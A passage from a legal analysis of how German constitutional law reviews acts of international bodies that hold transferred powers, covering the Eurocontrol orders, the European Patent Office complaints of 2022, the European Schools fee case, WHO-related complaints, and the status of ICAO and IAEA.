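2. Eurocontrol exercises non-German public authority. It owes its existence to a treaty between states, and it does not become a German authority because Germany helped to found it.
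3. Article 19(4) therefore does not guarantee a court against Eurocontrol's invoices.
4. This remains true if Germany broke its own constitution in transferring the powers. Such a fault does not turn Eurocontrol's acts into German ones.
5. It also remains true if the legal protection against Eurocontrol falls short of German standards. Article 19(4) does not give German courts a fallback jurisdiction (a "buffer" competence, in the English translation) to make up for this.

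The Court's answer depends almost entirely on reading "public authority" in Article 19(4) as German authority. The Court had already read the same words this way in the rules on constitutional complaints, and in 1967 it had refused to hear a complaint directly against a regulation of the European Economic Community. Most legal writers agreed. But the judges conceded that the wording of Article 19(4) does not settle the point. The words could also cover a fine from the Baltic radio office, which would affect the shipowner in Rostock just as a fine from a German authority would.

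The judges also objected to review on practical grounds. They accepted that German courts could "logically" review an international body's acts, but thought this would defeat the purpose of Article 24(1). If the courts of every member state could review the same charge, an airline might win in Munich and lose in Paris over a single flight, and the body might find it hard to do its work. The risk was real, since the German courts alone had disagreed about these invoices for years.

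This is a good argument for having one court instead of seven. It does not establish that the one court is good, and it does not help people dealing with a body that has no court.

In the Court's view, faults in the transfer do not entitle anyone to challenge Eurocontrol's acts in German courts. The Court also said in the same order that German courts and officials must not give effect to a transfer without a statute. The two rules are compatible because they deal with different situations. If parliament had never approved Eurocontrol's power to bill for the lower airspace, a German official would have had to refuse to help collect the money, but Article 19(4) would still not have entitled Firm X to sue Eurocontrol in Munich.

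German courts could also review the German rules behind the charge. The Commercial Court in Brussels had applied these rules without testing them against the Basic Law, because Belgian law left it to parliament to judge whether statutes were constitutional. The Constitutional Court thought this did the firms no lasting harm, since they had enough ways to raise the question in a German court.

### People with no court to go to

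The firms could at least go to the Belgian courts. If the treaty on the Baltic radio office provided for fines but not for appeals, and the office had immunity in every member state, the shipowner could not rely on Article 19(4) to challenge a fine in a German court under the reasoning of 1981.

The Court answered that her real grievance concerns Article 24(1). Effective legal protection is part of the rule of law, and parliament may exceed its power to transfer if it approves a body whose structure impairs that protection. She would then have to challenge the German act of approval. This answer is serious but awkward, because if she won, the office would lose its authority over every German ship, when she wanted only a hearing about one fine. Judges are likely to hesitate to grant such a broad remedy.

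Such a gap arose in *Klausecker v. Germany*, whose facts are reproduced in the legal database Lexploria. The European Patent Office refused to hire a man because he did not meet the physical requirements of the post. As an outsider, he could not use the office's internal appeal. The office referred him to the Geneva labour tribunal, which the Federal Constitutional Court had found adequate for Mr H. in Eurocontrol II. But the tribunal had already refused to hear another rejected applicant in the same position. Since the office has immunity in German courts, he lodged a constitutional complaint. It failed, and he took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights.

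### Direct complaints against the European Patent Office

By then the Constitutional Court had moved away from its 1981 position. In its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union, it said that acts of a non-German public authority can also affect people in Germany who hold fundamental rights, and that its task includes protecting them. In 2001 one of its chambers (panels of three judges that handle simpler cases) applied this to the European Patent Office in a dispute about the qualifying examination for patent attorneys, and other chambers followed.

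The Federal Constitutional Court's chamber decision *Gewährung von rechtlichem Gehör im EPA-Beschwerdeverfahren* (2010) shows how this worked. An Italian firm had obtained a European patent for an automatic wood-cutting machine, which had the same effect in Germany as a national patent. An Italian competitor opposed the patent, lost, and appealed to one of the European Patent Office's boards of appeal. On 6 July 2007 the board revoked the patent for lack of an inventive step. It held no oral hearing. Neither side had requested one, and both had asked for a decision as quickly as possible. The firm nevertheless complained to the Constitutional Court that the board had denied it the right to be heard.

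The chamber held that the firm could challenge the board's decision directly, and noted that this differed from the view in Eurocontrol I. It relied on a functional understanding of public authority, based on an act's effect on people in Germany rather than on who performs it. The revocation had taken away a right equivalent to a German patent without any intervening act by a German authority.

Under that last condition, the organisation had to have the power to affect individuals directly, and the particular act had to affect them directly too. An earlier chamber had applied the same test to measures of the International Monetary Fund. The missile judgment of 1984 had dropped direct effect as a condition for a transfer, but the chambers made it a condition for a direct complaint. Before a launch, therefore, nobody could have complained directly about NATO's decisions on using missiles, although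 the power to make them had been transferred. A refusal to hire someone probably fails the test too, because it does not change the applicant's legal position.

The Italian firm passed the test but lost its case. A complainant also had to show that the organisation generally and manifestly no longer guaranteed the protection of fundamental rights that the Basic Law treats as indispensable, and the firm had merely asserted this. According to the chamber, the firm should have examined the office's two internal remedies, their procedural rules and the boards' previous decisions, especially since the Court had found several times that the system was essentially equivalent to the German one.

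Hailbronner (2004), in *Immunity of International Organizations from German National Jurisdiction*, discusses the same standard for staff disputes and distinguishes "essentially similar" protection from identical protection, which leaves room for the peculiarities of international organisations. Complainants could bring a board's decision before the Constitutional Court, but to win they had to show that the organisation's legal protection as a whole fell short of the standard, not just that the decision was wrong.

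### The five complaints decided in 2022

In June 2016 the Court's Second Senate, a full panel that normally has eight judges, ruled that nobody can challenge the acts of European Union institutions directly by constitutional complaint. That raised the question whether the chambers could go on allowing direct complaints against the European Patent Office. Five such complaints were waiting or on their way, and the Senate decided them together. They appear in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022* (2022):

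| Lodged | Complainant | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | A German partnership | A board of appeal cancelled its patent |
| February 2013 | An Australian company | A board revoked its patent |
| April 2013 | 13 companies, one of them German | A board upheld their patent only in a narrower version |
| March 2015 | A single company | A board rejected its claim that the board's chair was biased, and later confirmed the revocation of its patent |
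| April 2015 | The same 13 companies | The Enlarged Board of Appeal rejected their claim that its chair was biased |

The Enlarged Board is the office's highest judicial body, but it reviews other boards' decisions only for fundamental procedural defects or the possible influence of a crime. All the boards belonged to the office's administration until a 2016 reform made them a separate unit.

All the complainants were patent owners, probably because an owner whose patent the office has revoked has no second chance comparable to an opponent's. Someone who opposes a European patent and loses can still ask the German Federal Patent Court to revoke it for Germany.

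On 11 October 2018 the judge in charge of the cases referred the complainants by letter to the 2016 judgment and to a 2018 order on the European Schools, which educate the children of EU staff. The judge also gave them an opportunity to add to their submissions. They replied that their complaints were properly argued and continued to challenge the boards' decisions.

On 8 November 2022, twelve years after the first complaint arrived, the Court dismissed all five as inadmissible. It gave four reasons.

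Companies based outside the European Union cannot invoke the Basic Law's substantive fundamental rights, including Article 19(4). This excluded five complainants: the Australian company and four of the thirteen (one American, one British and two Swiss). The British company filed its complaint before the United Kingdom left the Union, but the Court applies the conditions that exist when it decides.

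All of them had also relied on the right to be heard, the right to one's lawful judge, or both. Foreign companies can invoke these rights as well, but the Court held that only German courts can violate them, and the boards of appeal are not German courts.

The judges held that an act of an organisation under Article 24(1) is not an act of "public authority" that a constitutional complaint can challenge, so the complaints had no admissible target. This point was decisive for the later law. The judges saw no reason to treat Article 24(1) differently from Article 23, which adopted its basic mechanism for the European Union. They also said that the Constitutional Court cannot reverse such an organisation's acts, because the founding treaties normally give the organisation immunity. The ruling restored the 1981 position on direct complaints.

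In April 2020 the complainants argued that their complaints obviously included the German act approving the European Patent Convention. The Court found this insufficient because they had not explained which provisions of the convention violated which standards of the Basic Law, or whether they were challenging the original 1973 text, the revised 2000 text or the way the European Patent Office applied the convention.

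Finally, the complainants had not shown that legal protection at the office fell below the minimum standard, which requires, above all, effective access to an independent body. The judges saw "some arguments" that the boards had failed to meet this standard before the 2016 reform, which they thought had largely fixed the problem. The complainants had not discussed the earlier shortcomings in any detail.

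This was hard on the complainants. The German partnership lost its patent in 2009 to a board that was part of the office's administration, but the Court judged its complaint largely by the structure of a reformed board that had not heard the case. The ruling is consistent if the only question is whether German institutions must act now, since they need not correct a defect that no longer exists. But a complainant can wait so long for a judgment that the defect is fixed first, leaving no remedy for what happened while it existed. In hindsight, the chambers' earlier confidence in the boards also seems somewhat excessive.

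### Indirect review

The Federal Constitutional Court can still examine the German act of approval. It can also ask whether the organisation's organs later violated the minimum standard, and whether German constitutional organs, such as the Federal Government and the Bundestag, did what they could to uphold it. The Court considers the organisation's conduct as a preliminary question in a case about a German act or failure to act.

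In its direct complaint, the Italian firm asked the Court to condemn a board's decision. Under the 2022 order, the firm would instead have to argue that the Federal Government or the Bundestag had wrongly tolerated an appeal system that falls below the minimum standard. It could cite the board's conduct as evidence, but the Court would address its ruling to the Government or the Bundestag.

Challenging a failure by German organs to act also helps with timing. A complaint directly against a statute must normally reach the Court within a year after the statute comes into force. Parliament approved the European Patent Convention in 1976, so an inventor who lost a patent in 2009 would have been decades too late to challenge the approving statute. A failure to act can continue for as long as the defect does, so it presumably remains open to challenge.

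It is less clear what a successful complainant would get. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Constitutional complaints challenging the European Patent Office's system of appeal inadmissible* (2023) states that acts below the minimum standard are inapplicable in Germany. This is simple to apply to a fine, because German authorities would refuse to collect it. It is harder to apply to the revocation of a patent, because the patent should then still exist in Germany, and a German court might have to enforce it against a competitor who has relied on the European Patent Office's register. The Court did not have to resolve this, because every complaint failed at an earlier stage.

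Indirect review differs from the fallback jurisdiction that the Court rejected in 1981. A fallback jurisdiction would let a German court hear the dispute in place of the body's own tribunal and decide, for instance, whether the wood-cutting machine was inventive. Indirect review leaves that question to the boards, but it gives German judges a role when a body's legal protection is inadequate. To that extent, the order of 2022 goes further than Eurocontrol I, which treated the problem as one under Article 24(1) but did not explain what German institutions must do once a body is running.

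### What German institutions must do

According to the Federal Constitutional Court, the Federal Government and the Bundestag remain responsible after the vote on the treaty. They must continuously monitor how the body carries out its integration programme. If the body's protection of fundamental rights falls below the required level, they must take steps to close the gap, and if necessary to have the treaty amended. If the body acts outside its treaty, they must in principle use legal and political means to have the act rescinded. Until that happens, they must limit the act's effects in Germany as far as possible.

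The judges derived these duties from fundamental rights. In German law, such rights forbid the state to interfere with them and also oblige it to protect people from others when they cannot protect themselves. Here, the others include international bodies that the state has allowed to exercise power in Germany.

Germany cannot change a treaty alone. The European Patent Organisation has almost forty member states, so Germany's duty can only be to press for a change. This may not require a treaty amendment. The organisation's Administrative Council made the 2016 reform by adopting new implementing rules, without amending the convention. Every member state has a representative on the council, so Germany could raise the matter there.

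German institutions also have wide discretion, particularly in foreign policy. They violate their duty only if they do nothing, if their measures are evidently unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall considerably short of the aim. A government must at least raise the problem at council meetings, and if it does so at every meeting and is outvoted, it has probably done enough. A complainant may find it difficult to prove what the government did, since much of this work takes place in closed negotiations.

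### Isolated errors and structural deficits

The Court also held that the German act approving a body's treaty remains valid if the body merely misapplies the treaty in isolated cases. But if the body fails to uphold the minimum standard because of structural deficits, the act can become unconstitutional later, even if it was faultless when parliament passed it. This happens if the unconstitutional practice stems from the act itself and reflects a structural defect in the rules.

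Suppose an official of the Baltic radio office fines a shipowner and ignores her letter explaining that her ship already has a second radio. The treaty requires the office to consider such letters, so the fault lies with the official. Now suppose the treaty has the official who imposed the fine hear the appeal. Every appellant then faces a biased judge, however conscientious the official is, and the fault lies partly in the German statute that approved this arrangement.

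The Court applies the same approach to purely German statutes. A tax law is not void because one tax office misreads it, but it may be void if its own rules make unlawful collection the normal result. The approach also suits international bodies, because striking down an act of approval would harm everyone who relies on the body, including people it has treated well. But it does little for a single victim of an isolated error, who has to rely on the body's own appeals and, if the act is serious enough, on the German authorities' duty to limit the act's effects.

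This distinction will sometimes be hard to draw, because a complainant who knows only her own file cannot easily tell whether ten unfair decisions are separate mistakes or the result of a bad rule. The Court still requires her to argue the point in detail.

A challenge to an act of approval can succeed, as the Unified Patent Court case of 2020 showed. But the defect in that case lay in parliament's vote and was easy to verify, whereas a structural deficit in how a body treats people is much harder to prove.

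### Complaints since 2022

The next wave of complaints concerned the World Health Organization (WHO), whose members were negotiating a pandemic treaty and revising the International Health Regulations of 2005. One complainant argued that the WHO and its Director-General would receive legislative and executive power over Germany. A chamber of the Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen künftige Mitwirkung der Bundesrepublik an geplanten Änderungen der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften* (2023). She and many others had used a template from the internet. More than 1,600 other nearly identical complaints were then pending, according to the German news report *Karlsruhe weist Beschwerde gegen künftigen Pandemievertrag zurück*.

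The chamber held that the complaint came too early, because the government's part in negotiations has no legal effect inside Germany and a complainant can challenge an act of approval only once the Bundestag and the Bundesrat have finished dealing with it. She does not have to wait until the act comes into force, because by then Germany may already have bound itself internationally. The complainant had also failed to show what each draft article would do in Germany. The drafts provided for reports by states and for recommendations, but contained no sanctions against states.

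In July 2025 the Court considered Germany's duty to protect people from a foreign state, in a case brought by two Yemenis over American drone missions via Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. Security.Table's *'Ramstein proceedings'* (2025) reports that the Court found the Federal Government had no duty to protect in this case. The Yemenis' lawyer, Andreas Schüller, was somewhat encouraged that courts can review violations of international law at all, even if the hurdles are high. The case has limited relevance here because the United States is not an Article 24(1) body, but it suggests that the Court will be reluctant to tell the government how to deal with powers outside the government's control.

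The amended International Health Regulations came before the Federal Constitutional Court again after parliament had approved them. The WHO's assembly had adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the Bundestag passed the act of approval on 6 November 2025, and the Bundesrat consented that December. In *Unzulässigkeit einer unmittelbar gegen das Zustimmungsgesetz zu den Änderungen der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften* (2026), a chamber of the court rejected a complaint against the act on 27 March 2026. It found that the complainants had not explained how the act affected them personally, presently and directly, or shown that any sovereign powers had been transferred to the WHO in breach of the Basic Law. The chamber did not say whether the WHO had received any sovereign powers, so a complainant could still raise that question by pointing to a particular article and explaining whom in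 Germany it binds.

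## What limits apply and what legal protection the body must offer

Article 24(1) sets no limit on transfers, so the Federal Constitutional Court derived limits in Eurocontrol I by reading the article together with the rest of the constitution. Parliament has wide discretion over which powers it grants to an international body and how that body works, but it may not use Article 24(1) to attack the constitution's basic structure (*Grundgefüge*).

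The basic structure includes the legal principles behind the fundamental rights and effective legal protection. The Court took the condition about fundamental rights from its 1974 order on European Community law, known as *Solange I* ("as long as"). Article 19(4) did not entitle the airlines to sue Eurocontrol in a German court, but the judges called it a "basic norm for the whole legal system" and required parliament to give it weight when transferring powers. The Bundestag is a German authority, so the Basic Law binds it when it approves a treaty.

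The Court did not explain how this limit relates to Article 79(3). The basic structure seems somewhat broader than the core that Article 79(3) protects from amendment, because the Court referred to the principles behind the fundamental rights in general.

### Why protection need not equal Germany's

The judges did not require the body's legal protection to match Germany's in every respect, because they thought such a requirement would contradict the constitution's decision in favour of international cooperation. The other states would hardly accept it, and Germany would often be "incapable of making treaties" of this kind in practice.

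Eurocontrol had seven members by the time of the dispute. If Germany could insist on a copy of its own administrative courts, France and the other members could do the same, and no single system could satisfy them all.

This is a good reason not to require identical protection, but it does not show how much less protection is enough. States that give their own citizens access to independent judges might readily agree to independent judges for an international body too. The minimum standard is therefore important, and the 1981 orders described it mainly by applying it to two courts.

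### The Brussels courts

The Eurocontrol convention contained no rules on how an airline could contest a charge. The Court did not object, because airlines could work out from the organisation's seat and its terms of payment that Belgian courts had jurisdiction, and Eurocontrol attached the relevant provisions to its invoices.

The Federal Constitutional Court also thought it reasonable to expect a German firm to sue in Brussels. Article 24(1) allows transfers to organisations based abroad, so people must normally accept the difficulties of using a foreign court as long as their legal protection remains effective. The judges referred specifically to the courts of "a Western European State", so they might have looked more closely at a country whose courts they trusted less.

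The judgments of March 1974 showed that the Belgian Commercial Court had examined the disputes thoroughly, and the firms had submitted nothing to suggest that Belgian justice fell short of the rule of law. When the same panel of the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up an earlier complaint in 1974, it added that German public policy would prevent the recognition of a foreign judgment that violated the rule of law, as Stein quotes in *Der Beschluß des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 23. Juni 1981 zu Fragen des Rechtsschutzes*. This safeguard helps a firm if Eurocontrol has to enforce a judgment in Germany, but not if the firm has assets in Belgium.

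German courts, unlike the Belgian courts, could review whether the German rules behind the charge complied with the Basic Law. The Federal Constitutional Court counted this possibility as part of the firms' overall protection.

On this view, two incomplete remedies in different countries can together be adequate. This is defensible, since no court was better placed than a German one to judge a German statute. But a firm with both kinds of objection might need two sets of proceedings, and the Belgian court might order it to pay before a German court had ruled. A firm that objected only to how Eurocontrol calculated a bill would have had no German rule to challenge, and would have had to rely on the Belgian courts alone.

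### The Geneva tribunal

In the case of Mr H., the Karlsruhe programmer, the Federal Constitutional Court examined the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in more detail, even though it doubted that Germany had transferred any sovereign power over Eurocontrol's staff.

The judges concluded that the tribunal was a genuine court. States had created it by an act of international law, and it decided cases under a fixed procedure and only on legal grounds. The judges noted that its statute required members to be independent and impartial, and that H. had not shown that they were not. They did not discuss who appointed the members or how long they served.

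Access to the tribunal was also adequate. Geneva is some distance from Karlsruhe, and H. would have had to use one of the tribunal's languages, but the Court thought it reasonable to expect this of an official of a European organisation. This reasoning might not extend to outsiders who have not chosen an international career, such as a shipowner in Rostock fined by the Baltic radio office.

The tribunal's rules guaranteed a hearing and a minimum of equality between the parties. The parties were still clearly unequal in one respect, because the ILO could ask the International Court of Justice for a binding opinion on one of the tribunal's decisions and an individual official could not. The judges accepted this because they regarded the procedure as extraordinary. They added that the International Court had ways to learn the official's views.

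Finally, they found that the tribunal did use its powers, and that it considered itself able to order an organisation to extend a fixed-term contract, which is what H. wanted. Eurocontrol's conditions of employment also let staff who needed interim measures go to the tribunal without waiting for the Director-General to answer an internal complaint.

The judges measured all this against an "international minimum standard of elementary procedural justice" and the minimum requirements of the rule of law under the Basic Law. This test has some content, but the reasoning on independence was rather weak. A duty to be independent offers little protection if the organisation can decline to reappoint a judge who rules against it. The arrangement was better than the reasoning, because Eurocontrol had staff disputes heard by another organisation's tribunal instead of setting up its own.

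### The European Schools and their fees

The next important case was about parents who could find no court to hear their case. The European Schools teach the children of EU staff and admit other children for a fee if there is room. The EU and its member states run the schools jointly under a 1994 convention. There were 13 schools at the time of the decision, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Effective protection of fundamental rights must be guaranteed* (2018).

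A Board of Governors sets the fees. It consists mainly of representatives of the member states, with one member each from the European Commission, the teachers and the parents. The parents' representative may not vote on financial matters. If a family does not pay, the school treats the child as withdrawn, and no European School will take the child the following year. In the school year 2003/04, the Board raised some fees by more than 30 per cent. Several parents of children at the Frankfurt school thought the increases excessive.

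The convention provides for a Complaints Board to review the Board of Governors' decisions, so the parents went there first. On 8 November 2004 the Complaints Board's president declared that it had no jurisdiction. He reasoned that it could hear only the kinds of dispute listed in the schools' rules, and that the rules did not mention fees.

The parents then sued in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Zur Gewährleistung effektiven Grundrechtsschutzes bei der Übertragung von Hoheitsrechten auf zwischenstaatliche Einrichtungen* (2018), the full text of the order, describes what happened there:

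- The Frankfurt regional court took the case in 2006. The convention leaves "other disputes" to national courts, and the judges thought this had to include a dispute that the Complaints Board refused to hear. In 2007 they largely upheld the parents' claims, on the ground that the Board of Governors had to set fees fairly and could not choose any figure it liked.
- The higher regional court reversed this in 2008. It held that the school had immunity because fee disputes belonged to the Complaints Board, whatever the Complaints Board itself had said. Even if German courts did have jurisdiction, the parents would lose, because the fees covered only part of the school's costs.
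- The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, confirmed the school's immunity in 2009. It openly admitted that the parents faced a gap in legal protection. It blamed either the Board of Governors for writing inadequate procedural rules or the Complaints Board for misunderstanding its own powers, but held that neither fault gave German courts jurisdiction.

In August 2009 the parents lodged a constitutional complaint against the last two judgments and, indirectly, against the German act approving the convention. Their best argument was that the gap was built into the system. The Board of Governors wrote the rules on which of its decisions people could challenge, so it could protect any decision from review by leaving it off the list. The school replied that the 2004 decision had been a mistake that the Complaints Board had not repeated.

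### What the Court decided in 2018

The complaint failed on 24 July 2018, almost nine years after it was filed, but the judges used it to restate the limits on transfers. Parliament must ensure that an international body respects the essence (*Wesensgehalt*) of fundamental rights, the core that Article 19(2) protects even from German statutes. The duty begins when states set up the body and lasts as long as the body exists.

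Where a body exercises public authority directly over people in Germany, this minimum includes effective legal protection. The people affected need an independent tribunal with enough power to decide questions of fact and law. The Federal Constitutional Court also required that the tribunal "actually exercise" its jurisdiction. In the earlier case of Mr H., it had only observed that the Geneva tribunal did so.

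The Complaints Board had plainly not exercised its jurisdiction over these parents, but the Court rejected their complaint as inadmissible and so did not find a violation. The parents had not addressed the convention's wording, which gives the Complaints Board exclusive jurisdiction over decisions of the Board of Governors that burden individuals, and unlimited power of review in financial disputes. On that reading, the Complaints Board could have heard the fee dispute even though the schools' rules did not mention it. The parents had also failed to submit their school contracts and the 2004 decision in time, or to describe their essential contents.

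They also had not explained whether the fee was a contractual price or an act of public authority. They wanted constitutional protection against public authority, but they had gone to the civil courts. In Eurocontrol I, the Court had treated the route charge as sovereign partly because airlines could not avoid it. A family, by contrast, could choose a different school, though changing schools is difficult for a child halfway through.

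The parents' most serious omission was failing to analyse the Complaints Board's published decisions, which they needed to do to show that the whole system was defective. The judges refused to search the Board's online collection on the parents' behalf, but mentioned decisions from 2014 and 2016 in which the Board had reviewed fee increases.

Those decisions support the school's claim that the 2004 refusal was a mistake. They are also a reasonable answer to the parents' argument about the list, since the Board of Governors evidently could not prevent review by leaving fees off it. But the decisions did not help these parents. The Complaints Board wrongly turned them away, as the Federal Court of Justice had more or less conceded, and German courts then turned them away because the Complaints Board was responsible. The minimum standard did not help them either, because the error looked isolated.

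The Complaints Board's design seemed satisfactory. The Board of Governors appoints the Complaints Board's members, which would be worrying on its own, but it may choose only from a list that the Court of Justice of the European Union draws up. National authorities enforce the Complaints Board's decisions if the losing party does not comply.

### The requirements of 2022

The dispute over the European Patent Office produced a longer and more precise list. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 8 November 2022* (2022), an international body must offer the following:

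- A review of fact and law. Anyone whose rights an act may have violated must be able to obtain a decision on the merits. The body may not exclude this, make it practically impossible or make it unreasonably difficult without an objective reason.
- An independent tribunal, separate from the administration whose acts it reviews. Its members must not take instructions, and the administration should not influence them in subtler ways either. Somebody who worked on a decision as an official cannot later judge it.
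- A fair hearing. The parties must be able to comment on the facts and the law and to present their own evidence, and the tribunal must consider their main arguments.
- Effective sanctions. If the Baltic radio office fines an owner unlawfully, a tribunal that can only express regret would not be enough.
- Competent legal counsel, whom the parties can choose freely, and suitable means of attack and defence.

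The system is then judged as a whole, so it can meet the standard despite a weakness on one point if the rest of the system makes up for it.

One level of appeal is enough. A treaty that provides a second may restrict it to points of law or to extraordinary remedies. The judges noted that the Basic Law does not require more, and neither does the European Convention on Human Rights or the EU's own Charter. The narrow review by the patent office's Enlarged Board of Appeal is therefore acceptable.

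The Court also allowed international tribunals to differ from German courts in how they secure their independence. German judges normally serve until retirement, but international judges usually serve fixed terms, often renewable. Members of the European Union's Court of Justice, for example, serve six years and may be reappointed. The executive may also take part in choosing judges, as it does in Germany.

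The Court was even more flexible about the details of procedure. The complainants had objected to how the patent office kept minutes of hearings, but the Court found no minimum standard for minutes. It also accepted that the appeal boards may set themselves a new date if they cannot issue a decision within three months of the hearing.

### The patent office's appeal boards

Before July 2016, the boards of appeal formed a department of the European Patent Office, Directorate-General 3. Its head, a vice-president of the office, had to follow the president's instructions and by long practice also chaired the Enlarged Board of Appeal. An inventor who was refused a patent could therefore appear before a judge who was also one of the office's senior managers.

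The president of the office also had considerable influence over the other members. The Administrative Council, in which the member states sit, appointed them for five years, but only on the president's proposal. It consulted the president before reappointing them. Only the Council could discipline members, but the president could propose disciplinary action.

The rules also guaranteed that members were independent, took no instructions and could not lose their posts during their term without serious grounds. But the Court thought that someone who hoped for reappointment might feel some pressure, even if the president never mentioned a case. It concluded that several factors had threatened the members' independence, and that the short terms made matters worse. (Since the complaints were inadmissible, this was not a finding that the old system had violated the Basic Law.)

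The 2016 reform took the boards out of this hierarchy and gave them their own president, who answers only to the Administrative Council. The following year, the president of the patent office delegated most of the relevant powers to the new president of the boards, including the powers to propose members, give an opinion on their reappointment and suggest disciplinary action. A new six-member committee, with three members from the member states' delegations and three current or former judges, helps to oversee the system.

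The separation is still incomplete. The committee and the president of the office jointly propose the president of the boards, and members still serve terms of only five years. The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless found the new system good enough on an overall assessment. The five-year term had counted against the old boards, when the president of the office influenced reappointments, but the court accepted it once most of that influence had passed to someone else.

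The delegation was the weakest part of the reform, because a clause allowed the president of the office to take the powers back in exceptional cases. The judges held that doing so would violate the new implementing rules. That seems right as long as the rules remain in force, but the Administrative Council adopted them and can presumably change them. The German government would then have to oppose any change that brought the boards below the minimum standard.

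### How the standard has tightened

The two orders of 1981 and the order of 2022 differ in several respects:

| | 1981 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The constitution's basic structure and, for staff, an international minimum | A minimum standard read in the light of the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter |
| Independence | The judges' duty to be independent, with no evidence to the contrary | Also separation from the administration, and rules on appointment, terms and discipline |
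| When it applies | When states design the body | Throughout the body's existence |
| Levels of appeal | One accepted for staff disputes | One is enough |

The most important change concerns independence. The Federal Constitutional Court explained that the European Court of Human Rights has increasingly objected over the past 30 years to institutions that mix administration and justice, and that the Union's Court of Justice has become stricter since about 2000. Appearances also count, because people may reasonably suspect that a judge who belongs to an administration will be loyal to colleagues there. Since the German minimum follows the European case law, a tribunal that met it when parliament approved the treaty may later fall short, even if the tribunal itself hasn't changed.

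Both 1981 arrangements would probably still meet the stricter rule, because the Belgian courts had no institutional connection with Eurocontrol and the Geneva tribunal belonged to a different organisation. The rule mainly affects bodies that review their own decisions.

Critics have attacked the Court from both directions. In 1974 it had insisted that the European Community have a written catalogue of fundamental rights equivalent to Germany's, which many lawyers thought went too far. In *Der Beschluß des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 23. Juni 1981 zu Fragen des Rechtsschutzes*, Stein read Eurocontrol I as a retreat to the position of the judges who had dissented in 1974 and wanted the Community to match only the core of the German rights. He considered this extremely welcome if it meant that Community law would no longer have to pass German tests.

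In the patent cases, a German partnership and an Australian company argued that an appeal body must be independent and able to review decisions thoroughly. The Court agreed with this standard but held that the complainants had not shown that the patent office fell below it.

The patent owners have the stronger argument about practice. None of the bodies in these four cases failed the test. The two that came closest to failing, the Complaints Board of 2004 and the patent office's old boards, had changed before the Court ruled, so the stricter standard helped none of the complainants.

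Stein's side has a point about the future, though. In the European Schools case, the judges could observe that every participating state was a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so they were asking for little that those states had not already promised. A worldwide organisation would include many states that have made no such promise. If Germany insisted on a standard taken from European case law, it could become incapable of concluding treaties, which the Court warned against in 1981.

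## How German law treats ICAO, the IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors

The minimum standard of legal protection applies only to bodies that hold transferred powers. Several worldwide organisations make rules for German airlines or send inspectors into German factories, but it is not obvious that any of them holds such powers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal sets standards for air traffic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague carries out similar checks on chemicals. When the German government put the nuclear and chemical agreements before parliament, it relied on Article 59(2), not Article 24(1).

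### How an ICAO standard reaches a German airport

The Chicago Convention of 7 December 1944, which Germany joined in 1956, established ICAO. ICAO's Council, on which only some member states sit, adopts standards and recommended practices as annexes to the convention. Article 90 requires two thirds of the Council's votes for this. A new annex or amendment takes effect after three months or more, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. A standard can therefore take effect even if Germany opposed it.

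Article 38 takes away much of the force of this apparent lawmaking by majority. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference but does not need permission. Under Article 37, the states promise only to cooperate in reaching the highest practicable degree of uniformity.

If ICAO adopts a standard for wider stop lines on taxiways, the operator of Hanover airport does not have to repaint anything yet. Germany can file a difference and leave the lines as they are, or it can adopt the standard in a statute or a ministerial regulation. If Germany adopts it, the operator must obey a German rule and can contest it in a German court. The convention's other duties mostly work the same way. Under Article 3bis, in the official Swiss edition *Internationale Zivilluftfahrt*, each state must take suitable measures against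 the deliberate misuse of civil aircraft registered there. ICAO has no officials who could take such measures.

The European Union coordinates its members' positions on many of the ICAO annexes, including the differences they notify, and has turned a number of ICAO standards into regulations that apply in Germany without a German statute. A pilot over Bavaria may therefore have to follow a rule that ICAO drafted, but the rule binds her only because Germany transferred powers to the Union.

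### The rules over the high seas

The high seas are the one place where a state cannot opt out. Under Article 12 of the convention, the rules in force there are those established under the convention. In practice these are ICAO's rules of the air, which cover matters such as right of way. Each state must make sure that aircraft on its register follow these rules, and must prosecute anyone who breaks them.

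The Council's power to set flight rules over the high seas is the closest ICAO comes to a legislative power. If the Council changes a right-of-way rule, a German crew over the middle of the Atlantic has to follow the new version, even if Germany voted against it and wanted an exception. One could argue that Germany has given up part of its authority over its own aircraft.

Germany has probably transferred no sovereign powers here. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages explain in a paper on reconnaissance flights by aid organisations off Libya that the airspace above the high seas is under no state's sovereignty and is open to the aircraft of all states. Under the 1974 definition, a transfer means that Germany withdraws an exclusive claim to govern on its own territory, and it never had such a claim over the Atlantic. The Federal Constitutional Court had a similar doubt about Eurocontrol's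 staff. A German authority has to prosecute the crew, which also counts against a transfer, but less so, because Eurocontrol could not enforce its invoices itself either and the Court still regarded them as sovereign acts.

If this is right, Article 59(2) was a sufficient basis for Germany's accession to ICAO. The 1956 statute alone does not settle the question, since an act of approval can look the same whether or not it transfers sovereign powers.

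### Two kinds of inspectors in one nuclear plant

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Germany's plants already had inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had supervised nuclear material in its member states for years. On 5 April 1973 Germany, six other states and Euratom therefore signed a joint agreement with the IAEA.

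The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* (1973), the Federal Government's bill to approve the agreement, reprints the agreement's preamble, which describes Euratom in terms that fit Article 24(1) perfectly. The states had assigned "regulatory, executive and judicial powers" to common institutions, which exercised them in their own right and could act directly within national legal systems. There is no similar description of the IAEA. The states undertake to accept safeguards, and the IAEA has the right and the duty to ensure that they are applied. The government based the bill on Article 59(2) because the agreement dealt with subjects of federal legislation.

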